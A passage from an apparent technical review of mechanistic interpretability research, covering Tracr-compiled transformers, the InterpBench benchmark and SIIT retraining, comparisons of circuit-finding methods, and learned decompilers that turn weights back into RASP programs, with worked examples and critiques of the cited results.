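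Thurnherr answered that nobody can decompile a network that didn't compile correctly. That justifies removing the faulty networks, but it doesn't apply to the limits on time, size and length, which remove programs that Tracr could have compiled correctly. The final programs have 5 to 12 lines, so the one-line parity program and the two-line histogram are too short, and TracrBench's longest program, with 43 RASP functions, is far too long. A decompiler could fail on a network compiled from one of these programs simply because its training included no programs of that length.

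### Duplicates and constant outputs

The 533,000 programs also contain a lot of repetition. Thurnherr and Riesen ran each program in a sample of 10,000 on 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave exactly the same outputs as another program, and about 5% were character-for-character duplicates.

Two programs with the same outputs can still work differently. Adding 1 to every index gives [1, 2, 3, ...], and so does counting the positions up to and including each one. The first method uses only an MLP, while the second needs an attention head, so a decompiler can learn something from both. Different programs can also compile to identical weights, in which case no decompiler could determine which program it was meant to return. For example, squaring a variable that is always 0 or 1 has the same effect as leaving it alone, and Tracr builds the same lookup table for both.

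Duplicates are probably more common in the full dataset than in the sample, because each program has more others it could match. They are also a problem for testing, because probably at least one in 20 test programs already appeared in the training set. Thurnherr and Riesen drew their 1,000 test programs separately but from the same generator, and they don't mention removing duplicates.

Many programs have the same outputs as other programs because they hardly compute anything. Thurnherr found that a significant fraction of the programs return `None` at every position. Baker found that programs, especially longer ones, frequently gave the same output for every input. Neither published a count. One of Baker's two printed sample programs shows how this happens.

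| Variable | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `v1` | Subtract a constant from `indices` | Depends on the position |
| `v2` | Subtract `tokens` from `tokens` | 0 everywhere |
| `v3` | Multiply `v1` by itself | Depends on the position |
| `v4` | Combine `v2` with a constant using "or" | The same value everywhere |
| `v5` | Select every position | True everywhere |
| `v6` | Average `indices` over `v5` | The midpoint of the sequence |
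| `v7` | Select where `v3` is less than `v6` | Depends on position and length |
| Output | Average `v4` over `v7` | The value of `v4`, or the default where `v7` is empty |

The input tokens appear only in `v2`, where they cancel out. All inputs of the same length therefore give the same output, even though the program has eight lines and needs two attention heads.

Badly chosen constants have a similar effect. If the inputs are the numbers 1 to 5, the test "less than 6" is always true and passes on no information. Baker's generator usually avoids this by drawing constants from the same range as the inputs. But if an earlier line has added 3, the values run from 4 to 8 while the generator still draws constants from 1 to 5. It can then produce "less than 3", which is always false, but not "less than 6", which would be a useful test. Baker suggested tracking each variable's range during generation,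 but didn't have time to implement it.

Baker didn't consider constant outputs a serious problem, because the decompiler is supposed to recover each line from the weights, whatever the program returns. This is reasonable for scores that compare programs token by token, but not for tests of functional equivalence, where any two programs that always return `None` count as equivalent. Constant outputs are also a problem when someone retrains a compiled network, because the new network can learn to give the right answer without learning any of the steps.

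### Random programs or recognizable ones

Thurnherr and Riesen had already conceded Thurnherr and Scheurer's objection to random programs, writing that a person can need several minutes to work out what even one of their own short programs does. This makes random programs a poor choice for testing interpretability tools, and TracrBench a better one. If a network sorts a list, a researcher can quickly see whether a tool's explanation describes sorting.

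Half a million random programs are workable for training a decompiler because nobody has to read them, but the decompiler may become good only at the kind of program the generator produces. If each line had 20 equally likely choices, any particular six-line algorithm would have less than a 1% chance of appearing among 533,000 programs. Most recognizable algorithms of that length would therefore be missing from the training data. They would also be missing from the test data, because Baker, like Thurnherr and Riesen, tested on programs from the same generator used for training. Running the decompilers on the TracrBench networks that fit their size limits would show whether this matters.

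A generator could also start from recognizable programs and vary them a little at a time. Compiler researchers have used this approach to create training data for models that predict how fast a program will run. Many of the variants would be as pointless as the random programs, but they would contain pieces of real algorithms, such as the counting step in a sort.

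## Retraining compiled models so that their weights look learned

Because compiled weights are so sparse, a tool that finds the circuit in a compiled network might only be picking out the few components with nonzero weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that such networks are still a valid test. *InterpBench* instead trains new networks that keep the compiled circuit but have weights much like those of ordinary trained networks.

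### What passing or failing the test proves

Thurnherr and Scheurer expect any method that can interpret trained transformers to work on compiled ones too, because compiled ones are simpler. If they are right, a method that fails on compiled models will also fail on trained ones, but success on compiled models is only weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones. They therefore recommend using compiled models to test methods but not to develop them.

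Their inference holds only if compiled networks are easier in every respect that matters to a method, and for some methods they aren't. Many methods judge a component's importance by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the component's value changed slightly. Compiled attention is nearly all-or-nothing, so slight changes often have no effect. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 100 and 0. The second position gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the attention, and changing either score slightly leaves that share practically at zero. A gradient-based method would therefore rate the scores as unimportant, although swapping them would send all the attention to the other position.

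*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) showed this kind of failure in hand-built LSTMs, an older type of network. The gradients shrank as a setting pushed the network's internal values further into the flat part of their range. At the highest setting, one gradient-based method assigned zero importance to every input symbol.

Gradient methods can also fail on conventionally trained networks. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) examined small transformers trained to sort or reverse sequences and found that gradient-based attribution can overlook the components responsible for generalization. When a gradient method fails on a compiled model, the cause therefore needs to be identified. If flat attention caused the failure, the next step is to check whether attention is equally flat in trained networks.

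Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed methods work on trained networks. Of those that work, 90% pass the test on compiled models, and 60% of those that don't work also pass. A pass then raises the chance that a method works from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. A failure is more informative than a pass, but it would be conclusive only if every working method passed.

### Swapping activations between inputs

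Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) starts from a compiled transformer and a new transformer with random weights. The new model has the same number of layers but usually more attention heads, up to four per layer. SIIT assigns each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in that layer. The new model's remaining components should not affect its answer.

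Training then relies on interchange interventions. The procedure draws two inputs, a base and a source. It runs a model on the base, but replaces one component's output with the output that component would have given on the source. Three losses, one for each requirement, guide the training:

```
L_IIT      = Loss( compiled model on base, with component V taken from source,
                   new model on base, with V's counterpart taken from source )
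L_strict   = Loss( correct answer for base,
                   new model on base, with a spare component taken from source )
L_behavior = Loss( correct answer for base,
                   new model on base, with nothing swapped )
```

The first loss comes from an older method, interchange intervention training (IIT), and makes each assigned component do the job of its compiled counterpart. The third makes the new model give the right answers. *InterpBench* added the second, the strictness loss, because the other two aren't enough.

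They illustrate the problem with a model that computes 3x + 2 and a new network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the network adds up its components, and training has produced A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, where B and C are spare. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the swaps give these results:

| Component taken from the source | A | B | C | Output | Required output |
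|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The first two rows are correct, so the IIT and behavior losses are both zero and training could stop here. But B and C both depend on x, and the network gets the right answer only because their effects cancel. An accurate circuit finder would report B and C, and the benchmark would count them as errors. The strictness loss penalizes the 8 in the last row until B and C no longer depend on x.

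They can still contribute constants. If B is always 7 and C is always −7, every swap gives the required output, but setting B to zero changes the output from 5 to −2. Testing components by zeroing them would therefore still show that B matters.

### How well the new models keep the circuit

*InterpBench* contains 86 models. Of these, 85 come from RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The other model does a language task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", it should answer "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2.

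The creators ran their experiments on the first 16 RASP-based models, which they had trained until every swap on a separate set of validation inputs gave the required output. In further tests, swapping any single spare component essentially never changed the output in 12 of the 16 models, and in the worst case changed it 9% of the time. Models trained without the strictness loss often had spare components that affected the output.

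Results were worse in a harsher test that replaced all the spare components at once with their average outputs. Accuracy fell below 90% in nine of the 16 models, and even the model that only has to copy its input fell to 63%. The creators point out that changing so many components together can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But if a component's output never varied, replacing it with its average would make no difference. Some of the spare components' outputs therefore probably do vary with the input, in ways that matter little when one component is replaced but reduce accuracy when all of them are.

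Training for the other 69 RASP-based models used a modified strictness loss that swaps a random half of the spare components at once. This makes the network less likely to use one spare component as a backup for another. Each of the 69 models gave the required output in at least 99.6% of swaps.

The ground truth is still weaker than in a compiled model. A compiler puts the circuit into the weights, whereas SIIT only makes the network behave as if it had that circuit, and only for the swaps that training and validation cover. SIIT also treats each attention head as a unit, so it doesn't determine how the head's computation is split between choosing positions and copying values.

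### How realistic they are

The researchers compared the new models with ordinary ones trained only to give the right answers. One comparison used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much the distributions of weight sizes differed.

The other comparison used ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automatic circuit finder. ACDC removes each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output changes by less than a set threshold. The comparison measured the network's accuracy at many thresholds, with every connection ACDC rejected disabled, and checked whether accuracy rose and fell at the same thresholds as in the ordinary model.

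| Model | Difference in weights from an ordinary model (one task) | Correlation with an ordinary model under ACDC (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT only | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By both measures, the SIIT models are much closer to ordinary networks than compiled models are. The strictness loss may make them slightly less realistic, but the creators consider the differences between SIIT and IIT models too small to be sure.

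Similar weight sizes are weak evidence of similar structure. Shuffling all the numbers in a weight matrix would leave their distribution unchanged but ruin the network. The ACDC comparison is better evidence because it is based on behavior, but the ordinary model may solve the task with a different algorithm, as the one-layer sorting networks of Weiss and colleagues did.

The models are also unrealistically simple, which SIIT doesn't address. Each does a single small task, so it has too few features to need superposition. The evaluation left out sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating overlapping features, because testing them on these models would have shown little.

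### Ranking the circuit finders

A circuit finder typically scores each connection between components by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Researchers often grade these scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true connections accepted against the share of false ones accepted as the score threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true connection has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

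For example, suppose two true connections score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a true connection with a false one. The true one scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

*InterpBench* compares ACDC with four alternatives. Two are versions of Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible without changing its output. One version masks components and the other masks connections. Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients at several points between two inputs.

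| ACDC compared with | Probability that a random ACDC result is the better one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks components. Earlier comparisons used circuits that people had worked out by hand, and they found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing. Testing on known circuits therefore helped to settle which of the two works better.

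The other two results are less certain. The paper makes ten pairwise comparisons between the five methods, and with that many, one p-value of 0.028 could easily be due to chance. It also concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference isn't significant, but 16 cases are too few to show that two methods are equal.

InterpBench reports that the SIIT models have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they made no errors. This could explain why EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC, which doesn't. If so, the way the test networks were made caused the failure, even though their weights look natural. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but it can detect a sudden change between two inputs that the gradient at a single point misses. The paper calls its benchmark a worst-case test and claims that methods that fail on it won't work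 on large language models. The small gradients are a reason to doubt that claim for gradient-based methods.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer method, CircuitLasso, on 16 of the benchmark's cases. It made as many errors as EAP-IG on 11 of them, and the error counts differed by at most one connection on the other five. About 81% of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. With so many ties, these cases may be too small to show differences between the better methods.

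### Learning to find circuits across many networks

All of these methods start from scratch on each new network. Tan and colleagues instead trained one network on many known circuits and applied it to networks that were not in its training data. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, treats a transformer as a graph of components and connections. It describes each connection by the activations and gradients at its ends, measured on pairs of slightly different inputs. It then passes information between consecutive connections, a step called message passing, and estimates whether each connection belongs to the circuit.

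Tan and colleagues trained it on 25 cases and tested it on 16 others, most of them from *InterpBench*. The median AUROC was 0.946, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. Without message passing, the median fell to 0.926. That difference is small, since retraining with different random seeds moved each median by about 0.014. They also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks, and fitted it separately to each transformer. It reached 0.950 without seeing any known circuits, which makes it easier to use on real networks, whose circuits are unknown.

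A method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit, because few connections belong to the circuit. In the median test case only 5.7% do, which is about 15 in a network with 262 connections. A method that accepted 5% of the other 247 would add 12 false connections, nearly as many as there are true ones. Tan and colleagues also limited each method to as many connections as the true circuit has. Under that limit, a median of 53% of the connections Graph Circuit Learning chose were correct, and it found 46% of the true ones. ACDC did better, with 71% and 56%. Message passing mattered more here than it did for AUROC, since Graph Circuit Learning's figures without it were 38% and 30%.

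The ranking also depends on how one draws the curve. Tan and colleagues' main results use circuits of ten fixed sizes, and EAP-IG has the highest median. When they used every possible threshold instead, the order changed:

| Method | Median AUROC over all thresholds |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.855 |
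| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.848 |

EAP ranks third here, though it was by far the weakest method in the original comparison. The two studies used different selections of cases, so its earlier failure may have been due as much to the cases as to the method.

### Eight usable models from 30 programs

Tan and colleagues tried to retrain 30 TracrBench programs with SIIT. One didn't compile within their time limit, and 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behavior on new inputs, which left eight.

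At that rate, a suite of 1,000 retrained models would require about 3,750 programs. Training one of the original 16 usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor, so the whole suite would take roughly 4,000 to 30,000 hours. A well-funded group could afford that. Producing 533,000 retrained models, the number that Thurnherr and Riesen compiled, would take about two million attempts and hundreds of years of processor time. Baker's script could compile more pairs than that in an afternoon. Researchers have therefore trained learned decompilers mostly on weights straight from the compiler, although Baker also tried compressed and retrained models.

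A yield of eight in 30 is a rough estimate, and a better training recipe could raise it. A harder problem is that the programs that are successfully retrained may not be typical. Judging by their descriptions, about 40 of the 59 TracrBench programs in *InterpBench* apply one function to each item separately. These are nearly all the programs of this kind in TracrBench, but most of its other programs are missing from *InterpBench*. *InterpBench* doesn't explain how the 59 were chosen, but simple programs are probably easier to retrain.

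Such programs add little variety because each needs only a single MLP, so they all have the same circuit. Before splitting the data, Tan and colleagues removed 48 of the benchmark's models because these had the same circuits as eight others. They then grouped the remaining cases by how similar their programs or circuits were, so that no test case closely resembled a training case. The 25 training cases formed only seven groups. More programs will therefore help only if they need different circuits and SIIT can still train them.

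### Testing explanations as well as circuits

For 84 of the benchmark's models, Khan and colleagues gave agents the circuit and asked them to explain what its components do. For each component, an agent examined the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test the idea by changing the component's output. It then chose one of five labels for the role and described the component and the whole task in words.

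The best agent at labeling components, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the right label for 79% of them, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at identifying the overall task, and was correct 83% of the time. The agents were weaker at describing individual components, and none averaged more than 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with a sensible hypothesis but often went wrong when testing it, because the plan was incomplete or the code failed.

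Khan and colleagues then tried the method on a trained language model, Llama-3-8B, using a three-number addition circuit that other researchers had already described. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly. This is some evidence that success on retrained models carries over to ordinary trained models, although Claude might have remembered parts of the published analysis.

Sun and Toneva instead used SIIT to produce many networks that run the same algorithm. They wanted to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what it is. Their six programs check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and the other two look for repeated numbers. They assembled the programs from routines in *InterpBench*. They mention TracrBench only as background, but at least one of the routines, which counts how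 many items are smaller than each item, also came from TracrBench.

For each program, they trained 100 networks with 2 to 6 layers and 2 to 8 heads per layer. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. To compare networks A and B, their method takes a variant of A known to share A's algorithm and checks whether A's internal activations are more similar to the variant's than to B's. It then repeats the comparison with A and B swapped. If A and B run the same algorithm, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time. The resulting score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always the closer match.

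Congruity was high between networks made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, because all four begin with the same step and differ only in what they do afterwards. Between sorting and counting programs it was 0.01, so the method separated the two approaches almost perfectly.

Sun and Toneva also applied the method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of identifying "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had likewise found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share a different one. Both the method and the human analysis that found those circuits could be wrong, so their agreement is a weaker check than the test on the 600 small networks, where Sun and Toneva knew which program each network had been trained to follow.

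## How a learned decompiler turns weights into code

The decompilers trained by Baker and by Thurnherr and Riesen on their random programs work like translation systems, turning weight matrices into code. Neural networks take lists of vectors as input and produce them as output, so the designer has to split the weights into vectors and express the program as a series of choices from fixed lists.

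### Cutting up the weights

Thurnherr and Riesen turn each weight matrix into one token, a vector of 2,000 numbers. They flatten the matrix into a list, attach a label, and fill the remaining places with zeros. The label gives the matrix's shape, its layer and head, and its role (embedding, MLP, query, key or value). Each of their compiled transformers has 8 to 42 matrices, so the decompiler receives that many tokens. They also tried using one token per layer, and splitting all the weights into tokens without regard to matrix boundaries, but both did slightly worse in early experiments.

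Baker cuts each matrix into blocks of up to 512 weights. Each block has a label for the type of parameter and an end marker, which is 1 for the last block of a matrix and 0 for the others. Baker also tried adding a summary of the whole network to every block, with a 0 for each attention layer and a 1 for each MLP.

A matrix with 40 rows and 30 columns flattens row by row into 1,200 weights. In the first scheme, these fill a little over half of one token. In the second, they take up three blocks of 512, 512 and 176 weights, with end markers 0, 0 and 1.

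Flattening keeps every weight but hides how the weights were arranged. In a matrix 30 columns wide, two neighbors in the same column end up 30 places apart, and that distance changes with the width. Thurnherr and Riesen's label includes the shape, so their decompiler could learn to recover the rows and columns. Baker's labels omit the shape, and the first block ends partway through a row, two weights into the 18th.

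Padding can also be hard to distinguish from real weights, because most compiled weights are zero too. A matrix with more than about 2,000 weights doesn't fit into a token, and a decompiler with an internal width of 512 must first compress each 2,000-number token to 512 numbers. That probably does little harm to a sparse compiled matrix, but it could lose much of the information in a dense trained one. Baker's blocks are smaller than the width of the networks that process them, so they avoid this compression but make the inputs longer.

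Neither scheme includes Tracr's names for the dimensions, such as `hist=2`, so the decompiler has to infer what each dimension stands for from how the matrices use it.

### Writing a program as tokens

Thurnherr and Riesen use four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its inputs. Each token is one of 32 options, whose meaning depends on the operation. In a SequenceMap line, for example, the second token is a position in the list of two-input functions. The line number identifies the result, so the result needs no token. Baker adds a fifth token for the variable that stores the result, and always puts functions and comparisons before variables.

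The two-line histogram program looks like this in the two schemes, assuming that the first keeps RASP's usual order of inputs:

```
Four tokens per line
Select         tokens   tokens   ==
SelectorWidth  line 1   empty    empty

Five tokens per line
Select         ==       tokens   tokens   v1
SelectorWidth  v1       NA       NA       v2
```

(Baker's own version of this example has Aggregate in the second line, which is a slip. A diagram elsewhere in the thesis has the correct SelectorWidth.)

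Restricting each position in a line to certain tokens reduces the number of output values needed. Baker has 5 operations, 48 functions and other fixed arguments, and up to L variables in a program of L lines. If each of a line's five positions could hold any token, the line would need 5 × (53 + L) output values, or 340 for a 15-line program. With a separate list for each position, it needs 5 + 3 × (48 + L) + L, or 209. The thesis gives 149 + 3L, which leaves out the last term.

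Some tokens are also much easier to predict than others. Once a decompiler has identified SelectorWidth, it can fill in the two empty places automatically. If the variables are numbered in order, the fifth token of every line is predictable too, so token accuracies from the two schemes aren't directly comparable.

The arguments in Baker's programs are functions, comparisons and variables, apparently with no token for a constant. The printed programs have lines such as `Map(LAM_LE, v6)`, where `LAM_LE` means "less than or equal to" but the number to compare with is missing. If so, someone would have to supply that number before running even a perfectly predicted program. Thurnherr and Riesen avoid this by building constants into the functions on their list.

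### One program, many spellings

This program multiplies the count of each letter by its position, starting from 1, so "hello" gives [1,2,6,8,5]:

```
v1 = Map(x + 1, indices)
v2 = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
v3 = SelectorWidth(v2)
v4 = SequenceMap(x * y, v1, v3)
```

The Map line could also come second or third, since only the last line needs its result, and the two factors of the multiplication could come in either order. That makes six ways to write the program without renaming any variables. A decompiler that wrote a different version from the reference would lose marks even though its program was correct.

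Baker therefore put every program into a standard order, sorting lines by depth (the number of steps from `tokens` and `indices`) and then alphabetically within each depth. Here Map and Select both have depth 1, so they come first, in alphabetical order, followed by SelectorWidth at depth 2 and SequenceMap at depth 3. Sorting the whole program alphabetically would also give a unique order, but one wrong operation could then move its line far away and shift every line in between. Sorting by depth first usually keeps a wrong operation near its proper place.

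The same rule sorts the variables within a line alphabetically. This is harmless for multiplication, but it would make `v1 - v3` and `v3 - v1` look the same, and Baker doesn't explain how the encoding distinguishes them. Baker reports finding no prediction that broke the ordering rule, yet lists a Select with its arguments in the wrong order among the decompiler's mistakes.

A standard order doesn't help when the decompiler misses a line. Suppose it overlooks the Map and gets everything else as right as it can:

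| Line | Correct program | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Map, +, indices, NA, v1 | Select, ==, tokens, tokens, v1 |
| 2 | Select, ==, tokens, tokens, v2 | SelectorWidth, v1, NA, NA, v2 |
| 3 | SelectorWidth, v2, NA, NA, v3 | SequenceMap, *, indices, v2, v3 |
| 4 | SequenceMap, *, v1, v3, v4 | End of program |

Only 3 of the 20 tokens match, and all three are effectively line numbers, yet the prediction contains three of the four operations in the right order. Thurnherr and Riesen also compare tokens position by position, so a missing line can lower their scores in the same way.

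Baker considered matching each predicted line with the most similar line of the correct program, but rejected this because two 15-line programs can be matched in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, ways. However, the Hungarian algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the best match from the 225 distances between pairs of lines without trying every possibility. Using it wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because a missing line also changes the numbers of later variables, but it would identify the three recovered operations.

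### Shuffled neurons

Many different sets of weights can also compute the same function. For example, an MLP might have one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons multiply the input by 1 and −1 respectively and apply ReLU, and the output adds their results with weights of 5 and 7. Flattened into a list, the network's weights are 1, −1, 5, 7. Swapping the neurons gives −1, 1, 7, 5, which differs at every position but computes the same function. A layer with 20 hidden neurons has 20!, or about 2.4 quintillion, such orderings.

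In matrix form, with P standing for a reordering of the hidden neurons:

```
W₁ → W₁ · P        W₂ → Pᵀ · W₂
```

The two changes cancel because P · Pᵀ is the identity matrix. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) call a set of coordinates an "interface" when several matrices share it and must therefore reorder it together. The largest interface in a transformer is the residual stream, which all the layers share.

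Attention heads allow even more freedom. Baker wanted to add reordered copies of each network to the training data, but in 2023 knew of no method for transformers. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, worked out which changes are possible. Besides reordering the heads, one can change the two matrices whose product is `W_QK`. For any invertible matrix M:

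```
(W_Q · Mᵀ) · (W_K · M⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q · Mᵀ · (Mᵀ)⁻¹ · W_Kᵀ = W_Q · W_Kᵀ
```

The same trick works for the two matrices behind `W_OV`. Every head therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, and Tran and colleagues proved that these are the only ones under conditions that randomly initialized weights normally meet. A decompiler could avoid this part of the problem by reading the products `W_QK` and `W_OV` instead of the separate matrices.

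Tracr always lays out the same program in the same way, so a decompiler trained on its output can rely on fixed positions. Such a decompiler would probably fail on a shuffled copy of a network it had decompiled correctly. The problem is much more serious for trained networks, because training leaves neurons in no particular order.

One remedy is to put the neurons into a standard order, as Baker did with program lines. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) uses this approach in a proof, sorting each layer's neurons by their biases, the constants added to their inputs. But sorting by bias can't order neurons whose biases are equal, and Tracr produces many of these. For example, the hidden neurons in its block for a SequenceMap over categories all have a bias of −1.

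Baker proposed adding shuffled copies to the training data, and doing so greatly improved Atkinson's reader of image classifiers. But Atkinson also shuffled neurons without moving their connections, which ruins a classifier. The reader's accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so it had partly relied on general statistics of the weights rather than on what the network computes. Shuffled copies also don't always help. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) found that HyperDiffusion, which generates the weights of networks representing 3D shapes, produced no meaningful shapes once its training data included shuffled copies.

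A third approach is to design the reading network so that the order can't affect its answer. Both decompilers lack this property. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes readers without it as simple and flexible but often unable to handle new architectures. Many order-independent readers treat every neuron as a node in a graph, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Kozyra and Bronstein use interfaces as nodes instead, which cuts the number of nodes from about 84,000 to 301 for a transformer with 85 million parameters. Their reader was better than the alternatives they tested at ranking transformers of unfamiliar architectures by performance. It hasn't been used to write programs, but it could replace the part of a decompiler that reads the weights.

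### The network in between

Thurnherr and Riesen modeled their decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's system for turning speech into text. An encoder processes all the weight tokens together. A decoder then writes the program one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it has already written. The encoder and decoder each have four layers, with a width of 512 and 16 attention heads per layer. Thurnherr and Riesen tried up to 16 layers and widths of around 2,000, but the smallest settings worked best. The decompiler has roughly 30 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the networks it decompiles.

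Baker used the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in three sizes of up to 774 million parameters. Their input was not text, so Baker removed the layer that handles words and trained the rest from scratch. Two similar architectures, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, performed equally well, and only the number of parameters made a difference.

In GPT-2, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. Baker therefore placed the program after the weights, in the last 17 positions of the sequence, with 15 for lines of code and two for start and end markers. The network predicts a full line of five tokens at each position and produces all the lines in a single pass.

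Predicting every line at once takes little compute, but the lines may not fit together. Suppose Map and Select could come in either order, and the network assigns both orders equal probability. It would give each operation a 50% chance in both positions and could output "Map, Map". A decoder that writes one token at a time avoids this problem because it can choose Select after it has written Map. A standard order is therefore more important for Baker's design than for that of Thurnherr and Riesen, who don't describe using one. Baker expected step-by-step prediction to produce more valid programs, but ran out of time to test it. Another untested idea was to check the type of each predicted argument and replace any that had the wrong type with the next most likely argument.

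For training, Baker used cross-entropy loss, which penalizes the network according to how little probability it gave to the correct token. The loss for a line is the sum over its five tokens:

```
loss = −ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ln p₃ − ln p₄ − ln p₅
```

Thurnherr and Riesen don't name their loss function, but cross-entropy is the usual choice for a decoder like theirs. Under cross-entropy, a token adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives the correct operation a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

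This loss rewards reproducing the reference program, even if another program is just as good. When two equally common programs compile to the same weights and differ in one token, the decompiler does best by giving each version of that token a probability of 0.5. Its average loss on that token therefore can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Writing the inverse by hand

Tracr follows fixed rules, so a programmer could write software that reverses them without any training data. In the histogram network's `W_QK`, each letter matches only itself and BOS, so the comparison is `==`. The head copies only the BOS marker, which is how Tracr begins a SelectorWidth. The software could identify a Map over categories by feeding each possible value through the MLP and recording the results in a table.

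Decompiling the weights wouldn't always recover the original program text. Lindner and colleagues explain that Tracr merges consecutive item-by-item operations, so adding 1 and then doubling leaves the same weights as a single Map that computes 2x + 2. But it should always be possible to recover an equivalent program. One could check that program by compiling it and comparing the result with the original network, and the same check would work on a learned decompiler's output.

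In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained new transformers under constraints that guarantee an exact translation into Python. They borrowed some of the constraints from Tracr, including separate space for each variable, but they didn't decompile Tracr's models, and they explicitly contrast their goal with extracting rules from an existing network. Baker mistakenly described the paper as a method for decompiling Tracr's models into Python, and believed that someone had already built such a decompiler. The paper does show that exact translation is possible when the weights follow known rules, as Tracr's also do.

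Baker trained a decompiler anyway because a hand-written inverse would work only on Tracr's output and be of little use for conventionally trained networks. A learned decompiler can at least be trained again on less orderly weights, where hand-written rules would no longer apply. This is a reasonable bet, but success on compiled weights has little practical value in itself, because a hand-written inverse would be more reliable there and wouldn't need hundreds of thousands of examples. The case for learning depends on how well it works on compressed and retrained models.

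The case for a learned decompiler also depends on how far hand-designed methods can go. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite small, conventionally trained transformers as RASP programs and then look for a smaller program that is sufficient, without using a learned decompiler. Hand-designed methods can therefore work on trained networks, even if an inverse of Tracr might not.

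## How well decompilers recover programs from compiled weights

Researchers can score a decompiler's program by token accuracy, exact match or functional equivalence, and a program can do well on one measure and fail another. If the decompiler gets one token wrong in a 32-token program, its token accuracy is 97%, but the program fails exact match. Whether an error breaks functional equivalence depends on what it changes. Writing "add 2" instead of "add 1" would normally change the outputs, but swapping the two factors of a multiplication would not.

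### Two ways of running one decompiler

Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler on 1,000 newly generated programs. The decompiler writes a program one token at a time, using the earlier tokens. In one test mode, those earlier tokens always come from the correct program, even where the decompiler got them wrong. In the other, they come from the decompiler's own output. Only the second mode is possible in practice, because nobody has the correct program for a network they want to decompile.

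| Share of the 1,000 programs | Correct earlier tokens supplied | Decompiler continues its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Functionally equivalent | 41% | 73% |

It seems odd that the decompiler writes fewer working programs when it gets help. The reason is probably that a program can have several correct versions. Here are two ways to write the first two lines of a program in which neither line depends on the other:

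```
Correct program                     Equally good version
Map      x + 1    indices  empty    Select   tokens   tokens   ==
Select   tokens   tokens   ==       Map      x + 1    indices  empty
```

Suppose the decompiler gives Select a slightly higher probability than Map as the first token. If it continues from its own output, it fills in the inputs of Select, writes the Map on the second line, and uses the new line numbers from then on, so the program works. If the test supplies the correct tokens, the decompiler still writes Select first, but it then receives Map instead and continues with Map's inputs. The first line of the assembled program is then Select with the inputs "x + 1" and `indices`, which isn't valid. Thurnherr and Riesen give the same explanation in general terms, saying that a decompiler with access to its own earlier lines can stay consistent with them.

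The 60% and 41% figures are therefore for patchwork programs that nobody would use. In the realistic mode, 47% of the programs differed from the original but gave the same outputs. Another 18% ran but gave different outputs, and 9% didn't run.

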